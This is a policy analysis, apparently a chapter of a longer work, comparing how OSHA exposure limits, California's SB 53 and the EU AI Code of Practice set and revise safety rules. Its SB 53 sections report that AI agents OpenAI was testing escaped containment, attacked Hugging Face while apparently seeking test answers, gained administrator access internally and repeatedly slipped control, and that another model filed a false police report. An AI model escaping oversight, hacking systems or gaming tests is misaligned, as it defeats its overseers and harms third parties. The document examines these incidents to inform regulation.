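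The limit for beryllium, a light metal used in aerospace and electronics, changed after the main manufacturer stopped waiting for OSHA. The Atomic Energy Commission set the old limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre in 1948, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. That limit greatly reduced deaths from acute beryllium disease, but researchers later found lasting damage in people exposed below it. OSHA first proposed a lower limit in 1975. Claims Journal (2015) attributes the decades of delay that followed to industry opposition and slow regulation.

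In 2012 Materion, the only American producer of pure beryllium metal, and the United Steelworkers, which represented many of the exposed workers, sent OSHA a model standard they had written together. They proposed cutting the beryllium exposure limit by 90%. OSHA had just moved its own beryllium project to a list of "long-term actions", according to Safety+Health's *‘Ready-made formula’*. In August 2015 OSHA proposed a limit of 0.2 micrograms and estimated that it could prevent nearly 100 deaths a year. OSHA issued the final rule in January 2017.

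Materion had started the talks with the union. In a joint statement reprinted in MRO Magazine's *Materion Corporation and United Steelworkers Applaud Proposed OSHA Standard for Beryllium* (2015), the two said their approach put worker protection first and was also "economically beneficial" for workers, customers and the industry. We can only guess at Materion's motives, but a dominant producer has plausible commercial reasons to ask for tighter regulation of its own product. Customers may avoid a material they think will make their staff ill, and a binding rule applies to competitors too.

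Industry in a sense wrote the beryllium standard, which was ten times stricter than the limit it replaced. The union had to agree to the model standard, and OSHA had to make its own findings and hear objections before adopting a rule. Even with the largest producer and the union in agreement, the process took about five years.

### OSHA's tables of stricter limits

For most substances, OSHA has not attempted a new rule. In October 2013 it published tables comparing its binding limits with those of California, NIOSH and ACGIH, to direct employers to better limits. According to *The truth that sickens and kills* (Johnson, 2013), David Michaels, then head of OSHA, told reporters that many of the agency's limits were "dangerously out of date" and that complying with them would not guarantee workers' health. He said that during the clean-up of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, OSHA had seen workers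 fall ill at exposures below some of the limits.

The tables did not change what inspectors could enforce. Michaels called them "enforcement neutral", meaning that OSHA would not assume employers knew about the stricter values and would not cite anyone for exceeding them. He also played down the idea that OSHA would often use the Act's general duty on recognised hazards to require exposures below its own limits.

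The table below gives four examples. All the 1971 values came from ANSI and are averages over a shift. The California figures are those OSHA listed in November 2021. The NIOSH figures apply to shifts of up to ten hours.

| Substance | Federal limit, 1971 | Federal limit, 2026 | California's limit | NIOSH's recommendation, as OSHA lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 200 ppm | 200 ppm | 10 ppm | 100 ppm |
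| Carbon disulfide | 20 ppm | 20 ppm | 1 ppm | 1 ppm |
| Trichloroethylene | 100 ppm | 100 ppm | 25 ppm | Carcinogen, no number shown |
| Beryllium | 2 µg/m³ | 0.2 µg/m³ | 0.2 µg/m³ | Carcinogen, no number shown |

The alternatives also have gaps. NIOSH's *New Policy* explains that under its older policy the agency gave no number for most carcinogens and recommended only the "lowest feasible concentration". It did so out of caution, but an employer cannot easily design ventilation around that phrase. NIOSH has since aimed to set numerical limits for carcinogens whenever possible. ACGIH publishes numerical limits, but they are copyrighted, so OSHA links to ACGIH's website for them.

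The recommending bodies also disagree, and ACGIH's limits are not always the strictest. For chloroform in 2013, OSHA's limit was 50 ppm and ACGIH's was 10 ppm. California allowed an average of 2 ppm, while NIOSH recommended no more than 2 ppm over 60 minutes. An employer who wants to protect workers better than the law requires still has to choose between several numbers and work out why they differ.

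### California and Oregon

California's limits are law inside the state. OSHA lets states run their own programmes if they are at least as protective as the federal one, and it describes California's list of limits as the most extensive among those states. The California Department of Industrial Relations says in its introduction to the list that the limits reflect current medical opinion, with doubts "resolved on the side of safety".

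A furniture factory in Texas, which follows the federal limits, complies with the law if its air averages 150 ppm of toluene. In California, the same concentration would be 15 times the legal limit. California, like OSHA, has to consider risk and feasibility when it sets limits. Its longer list suggests that these requirements do not by themselves prevent updates, and that the amount of proof federal courts demand from OSHA matters more.

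Other states have acted on single substances. In 2021 Oregon added an average limit of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre for manganese, which welders inhale in fumes (Oregon OSHA, *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit*, 2021). It kept the existing ceiling of 5 milligrams, which is still the only federal limit. Manganese was one of the seven substances that federal OSHA studied in the late 1990s and then dropped.

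But a state's limits can become outdated too. California set its 25 ppm limit for trichloroethylene, a metal degreaser, in 1988, before scientists had confirmed that it causes cancer in people. In November 2026 the state's standards board proposed an average of 0.24 ppm, about a hundredth of the old figure. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026), the board calculated that working a full career at 25 ppm would cause cancer in 106 of every 1,000 people, compared with one in 1,000 at 0.24 ppm.

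The board estimated that the change could prevent 376 cancers among the 3,582 people employed by businesses that report using the chemical. That figure is 3,582 multiplied by the fall in risk, 105 in 1,000, so it assumes that all of them are exposed at or above the old limit. The real number is probably much lower. But the risk to someone who does work at the old limit does not depend on that assumption, and the federal limit is four times higher than the old one. Public comments on the proposal were due by 17 December 2026.

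### The Environmental Protection Agency's workplace limits

The most ambitious recent attempt to bypass OSHA's list came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Toxic Substances Control Act lets EPA restrict chemicals that present an unreasonable risk, including to workers. In 2024 EPA used this power to set workplace limits for several solvents far below OSHA's. For perchloroethylene, the dry-cleaning fluid from the 1992 case, it chose 0.14 ppm, compared with OSHA's 100 ppm.

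By December 2026 these limits gave workers little protection. The rule for methylene chloride, a paint stripper and industrial solvent, had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an exposure limit of 2 ppm. The Fifth Circuit vacated the rule on 15 September 2026, so companies no longer have to meet any of its requirements (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). OSHA's 1997 limit of 25 ppm still applies.

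The court's reasons resemble those that defeated OSHA in 1992. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges held that EPA's risk assessment lacked substantial evidence and did not use the best available science, which the Act requires. They also expected EPA to give robust reasons before discounting information in its record. EPA was a different agency acting under a different law, but it still had to prove each number in detail.

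EPA itself delayed two other limits. Private facilities using perchloroethylene had to meet the new limit by March 2026. In July, after that deadline had passed, EPA moved it to September 2027 (Borst 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*). EPA also gave facilities using carbon tetrachloride an extra year. It said the delays would give companies time to install monitoring and safety equipment.

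After OSHA's two failed attempts to lower the federal limit for perchloroethylene and EPA's delay, the federal limit employers must meet is still the 100 ppm that OSHA took from ANSI in 1971. California enforces 25 ppm.

### Who works under the 1971 numbers

Recommended limits have changed more often than legal ones, but their effect depends on who uses them. *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date* (Johnson, 2016) gives some idea of who does, based on a 2016 survey of subscribers to a safety magazine. Of the respondents, 85% said they used OSHA's limits, 35% used ACGIH's and 24% used limits set by their own company, which were almost always stricter than OSHA's. Respondents could name more than one, but at least 41% used neither ACGIH's limits nor their own company's.

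The survey probably makes the situation look better than it is. People who subscribe to a safety magazine mostly work for employers that have safety staff, and a small workshop without a hygienist is unlikely to know that stricter limits exist. OSHA likewise says that many large organisations have felt obliged to adopt internal limits.

Following limits stricter than OSHA's benefits large companies as well as their workers. Meeting OSHA's limit protects an employer from a citation, but Johnson points out that it may not protect the employer in a lawsuit when stricter limits are publicly available online. Because the federal limits are so widely discredited, a company has a better defence if it can show that it followed a lower one.

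A company can also choose its own internal limit, decide where to apply it and later raise it without asking anyone, and OSHA cannot cite the company for exceeding it. Workers benefit for as long as the company keeps to its policy. That may be a long time at a firm that has a good safety department and fears lawsuits, but employees elsewhere have no claim to the same protection.

The few legal limits that did change covered those employees. The vinyl chloride limit applied to every plant, including those whose owners had insisted it was impossible to meet, and it was far stricter than the voluntary limit at the time. Legal limits have been slower to change than recommended limits for most substances, but recommended limits have not been a substitute for them.

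The workers protected only by the 1971 limits are mainly those whose employers set no limits of their own, in states that follow the federal list. They can often compare the legal limit with ACGIH's, because OSHA requires the safety data sheet for a hazardous chemical to list both. But if an employer meets the legal limit of 20 ppm for carbon disulfide and not ACGIH's lower one, an OSHA inspector will ordinarily have no grounds to object.

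## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for breaking it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature, in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), observed that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Unlike OSHA, which copied ACGIH's numbers into its own tables, California lets each developer write its own framework and binds only that developer to it.

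### Which developers the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original training and another 3 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer.

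Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Only large developers must have a framework. The section on penalties also mentions only large developers, so a start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million must report a serious incident but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't.

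The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

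### What a framework must describe

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Five concern assessing and controlling risk: setting thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, applying the safeguards that follow, reviewing both before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, using outside assessors, and managing the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight. The other five are securing unreleased model weights, responding to incidents, setting up internal governance, updating the framework, and using outside standards.

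A developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the Act specifies little about what that approach should be. A developer could meet the requirement on outside assessors by promising them early access to every model, and probably also by explaining that it will consult them only in unusual cases. There is some minimum, because the Attorney General can seek a fine when a developer fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a court might reject a framework that was empty on one of the topics. But the Act sets no standard for how much detail is enough.

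The outside standards that a framework must address are "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This requirement resembles the incorporation by reference that made the 1968 list binding, but has much less effect. The Legislature named no standard, gave no date and appointed nobody to decide what the industry's consensus is. A company that follows only part of a published standard can comply by describing how it does so. A lagging company does not have to catch up when practice across the industry improves, and companies can cite the consensus in their defence if practice deteriorates. The wording matters most when a developer commits to a particular standard in its framework, because it must then keep that commitment.

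### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion determine which harms a framework must deal with, but not how likely such a harm may be before a developer has to hold a model back. Developers can set that limit with risk acceptance criteria, which are tests written in advance for deciding whether a model's risk is low enough to proceed. SB 53 sets no such criteria. It does not clearly require developers to write any, since a company can describe its capability thresholds, safeguards and review process without stating how much remaining risk it will accept.

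Suppose two companies each estimate a 2% chance that their new model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. One company's framework permits release only if the estimate is below 1%, and the other's permits it below 5%. If both release their models, only the first has broken the law, although the public faces the same estimated risk from each. The same can happen when frameworks use verbal tests, such as whether safeguards are "adequate", instead of percentages.

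The table sets out how the Act divides these decisions.

| Subject | Fixed by SB 53 | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in scope | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | How to estimate the chance of such harm |
| Dangerous capabilities | The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds | Where each threshold lies and which tests to run |
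| Safeguards | The framework must describe how they follow from the assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
| Release | The framework must describe the review that comes first | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
| Outside assessors | The framework must describe their use, and the report on a new model must give the extent of their involvement | Whom to invite, when, and with what access |
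| Changes to the framework | A yearly review, and publication of material changes with reasons | Whether to tighten or loosen the rules |

In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee, but it did not make such care a duty. SB 53 gives the state little basis to object to a careless framework if the developer follows it and reports on it truthfully.

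This arrangement also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. If a developer commits to a specific test before every release, the state can show that it skipped one, whereas a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break. Publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness, because customers, journalists and competitors can see which ones lack substance.

### How a developer can change its duty

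A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. A company could meet the requirement by writing that a safeguard had become too expensive or that its competitors had dropped it.

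The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework appears to run from the change, so a new rule can take effect before the public sees it. A developer could remove a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, release a model without it the next day, and publish the new text on 31 March. However, a large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the other steps it took under its framework. An attentive reader might therefore notice a missing safeguard before the amended framework appeared.

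Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Act also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

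OSHA needs years of evidence and hearings to change an exposure limit. A developer can tighten its framework within days of discovering a new danger, which is a good argument for letting companies write the rules, but it can also loosen the framework just as quickly.

### Incident reports and penalties

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

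The public will see little of this material, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report can include only anonymized, aggregated information.

The Act's nearest equivalent to a moving reference is in its rules on incidents. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. The office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, for example because federal officials weaken it. Under OSHA's old labelling rule, by contrast, a new ACGIH list took effect without any official having to check it.

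A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. Fines for several violations could total more, but the Act does not specify how to count violations.

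### How the text was made

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate, an unusual step that Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for the expert advice that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

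Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025). In July, after the expert report came out, Wiener added the main duties for developers. More legislators opposed the amended bill, which the Assembly passed by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate accepted by 29 to 8 the next day.

OpenAI opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes. The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project. Industry therefore influences what SB 53 requires less through its part in drafting the statute than through the frameworks, which companies had begun to write before the bill existed and still control.

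An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General revise the definition of a "large developer" by rule so that the law could respond to technological advances, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions but can only recommend changes, and the Legislature has to pass another bill to make them. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, with another every year after that. It must take account of views from industry, academics and others, and it should favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

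Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to include a way to update such thresholds, and SB 53 only partly follows that advice. The yearly report at least requires a review of the definitions, whereas the Occupational Safety and Health Act required no such review of the 1971 limits. Legislation can also be quick. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, while OSHA's standards took nearly eight years on average. But as the veto of SB 1047 suggests, a bill can fail for political reasons, even when the department has shown that a definition is out of date.

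The required review is also narrow. It covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which together determine who has duties under the Act. It does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", which determine what those developers have to manage and report. The gap found in July 2026 was in the definition of an incident.

### The OpenAI break-in

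That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a court complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

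The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho found. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the Act require actual harm. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Nobody is known to have been injured at Hugging Face, and any damage involving the five datasets would be far below $1 billion.

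The fourth kind comes closest to what happened. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. But the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into another company for days without OpenAI noticing. Someone could argue that agents able to do this increase the risk of a much larger attack, but the state evidently did not read the definition that way.

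SB 53 did cover OpenAI's internal testing in that it required the company's framework to describe how it managed the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. But the law did not require OpenAI to report such an event when one occurred.

The Act also defines "critical safety incident" inconsistently. The definition for whistleblowers is slightly wider than the one for companies' reports, because it includes thefts of model weights that damage property but hurt nobody. If thieves stole a model's weights and used them to take $100 million from a bank, the theft would count as an incident under the whistleblower rules, but the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

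OpenAI responded in August by asking California to strengthen the law it had opposed. It wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted better protection against models that get around a company's internal security. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

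A definition that a company writes after its own accident may fit that accident better than others. OpenAI's proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but miss some other events of 2026. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which is not a third party. Another lawsuit mentions an AI model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, which can be done without breaking any security control.

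### Enforcement in 2026

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, but outsiders had begun to compare companies' conduct with their frameworks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If the group is right about the facts, the case illustrates the law's main strength. No statute required OpenAI to make that commitment, but the state could enforce it once it was in the framework. The Midas Project can only publicise the matter, since only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act.

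Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

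Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

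The older laws carry smaller fines but offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he sued, so he would have to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Under the older laws, he can also ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 leaves such remedies in place because its duties add to other laws rather than replace them.

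In November the advocacy organisation Public Citizen and three other private groups brought the same kind of suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money, and lists attacks by AI agents on targets including an Australian government health database. Courts had not ruled on either suit by early December.

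Bonta's suit also showed how little the state had known about incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the state's reading of the threshold is correct, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report few, if any, of these incidents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. ACGIH's committee similarly depended on companies for evidence in the 1960s.

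### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, is the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. It appeared six days before Bonta filed his suit. The report describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate AI too early, but may see serious harm come first if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it allows government to verify what they report.

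Singer was also a leading author of the 2025 expert report that first outlined the approach, so this is partly a defence by its designers. Still, it openly acknowledges that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become real, and that California will need to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. It also calls for a stronger system of evaluation and for a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and may improve itself very rapidly.

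The argument for trust is stronger than the argument that SB 53 verifies developers' claims. In 2025 nobody in state government could have written a sound numerical limit on catastrophic risk, and a poor one might have lasted for decades, as many exposure limits did. But under SB 53 the state mainly receives incident reports, summaries of internal assessments and complaints from employees. The Act gives no agency the power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or demand the full results behind a summary. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under other powers, but that is a slow way to check a claim about a model that its developer may replace within months.

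Ziosi and colleagues also warn that early decisions about SB 53, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. That makes the missing reports more serious. If SB 53 did not require reports on most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control, lawmakers have to rely on what companies volunteer.

### New York and Illinois

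SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline helps only with incidents that the law's definition covers.

Copying a statute has much the same effect as adopting a dated edition of a private standard. If California widens its definition of an incident, states that copied the old one keep it until their own legislatures act. A developer that operates nationally may follow the strictest version everywhere, but it does not have to.

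### Independent verifiers and auditors

California has since passed two laws that could supply some of the missing verification. Governor Newsom signed both shortly before issuing an executive order on AI safety in September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These descriptions come from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

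While SB 813 was still a bill, an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described it as centred on a new state body, the California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would develop and publish standards and procedures. The analysis also noted that several bills had proposed independent audits of AI systems but that California had not yet enacted such a requirement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version of the bill on AI auditors as setting minimum standards for audits under any state statute, so it would regulate auditors whenever another law called for an audit.

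As described, the two laws create a supply of people qualified to check a developer's work but do not require the developer to give them access. SB 53 does not require it either, since it only makes a company describe how it uses outside assessors. Customers or insurers could still start asking for a registered auditor's approval, and any later law that requires audits will have auditors ready. The auditors' value will depend on who pays them and what they measure. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass.

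### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom's September order also asked experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The order followed what CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as alarm over rogue AI incidents, and it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. California's Government Operations Agency released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

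Under the main recommendation, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, a task SB 53 leaves to the companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, which SB 813 and AB 1405 appear to make possible but not compulsory. Testing during training would cover unreleased models, such as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

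The recommendations would also expand incident reporting. Developers would need verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These shutdown provisions bring back a central idea of SB 1047. But a shutdown order is only useful if officials learn of the danger in time, and in July OpenAI itself did not know for days that its agents were attacking another company.

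The state would also be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. That definition may be hard to apply, because AI already does much of the programming at leading laboratories and a company could have a person approve each step without really examining it. A workable cap would need some measure of how much of the research AI does, and regulators would have to be able to check it from outside the company.

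This is still a proposal. The executive order started the work, but baseline standards and shutdown powers would need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on the proposal, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lawmakers would then face questions they did not have to answer in SB 53, including how much risk the baseline allows, what evidence the state needs before tightening it, and whether an agency can change it without a new statute. If the Legislature writes the baseline into statute, every later revision will need another bill. An agency such as the commission described in the analysis of SB 813 could revise it more quickly if it did not have to meet a burden of proof like OSHA's.

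### Federal proposals

Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, but none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

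## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union put binding duties in a statute, the AI Act, and left most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code write their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds, as large developers do under SB 53. But they must also justify those thresholds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

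### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the most advanced capabilities and could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

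Article 55 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that fill in the detail. Providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.

A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission then assesses whether those means are adequate. It promises signatories more trust in return for openness about their methods. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines once the Commission had confirmed the Code as a compliance tool. Meta refused to sign and could still show compliance by other means, so the US administration went too far when it accused the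 Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But the Code is not entirely voluntary if refusing makes a company's regulator more suspicious.

A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than the Code. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators start by assuming that it meets the duties the standard covers. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues offer no such presumption in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, writing that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could rely directly on Article 55 if it found a signatory's protection against cyberattacks too weak, even if the signatory had followed every measure in the Code.

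Outdated text in the Code is less of a problem than it was in the 1971 exposure limits, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk stays in force whatever the Code contains. However, a company that has followed a method the Commission endorsed would have a good argument against a large fine.

### Which companies have signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In an early count, TechInformed found more than 25 signatories.

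The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and a company that neither has nor plans such a model doesn't have to sign it. Many of the 21 companies on the list are small, so the chapter probably governs the work of far fewer than 21. Still, it covers most of the leading American developers.

Meta called the Code too restrictive and said it would send Europe "down the wrong path". xAI described the chapters it refused as "overreach". No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. These companies must still comply with the Act if they supply models in the EU.

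### From framework to release

The Safety and Security chapter requires a signatory to complete a procedure before it puts a model on the EU market. The signatory must first write a framework that contains its acceptance criteria and outlines the safeguards it will need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

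A company must notify the Commission when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk. It must approve its safety framework internally within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before the model's release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

The company then identifies the risks, which for every signatory must include these four: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The company must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights.

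For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The tests must include open-ended exploration so that testers can find behaviour they did not expect. The company can give its estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

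The company compares these results with its criteria and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the company used no outside evaluators, it must explain why the Code allowed that.

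A company updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. It must do so sooner if something seriously undermines the justification, such as a new ability or a near miss. A near miss at another company can count if the two models are similar.

### Where the company chooses the threshold

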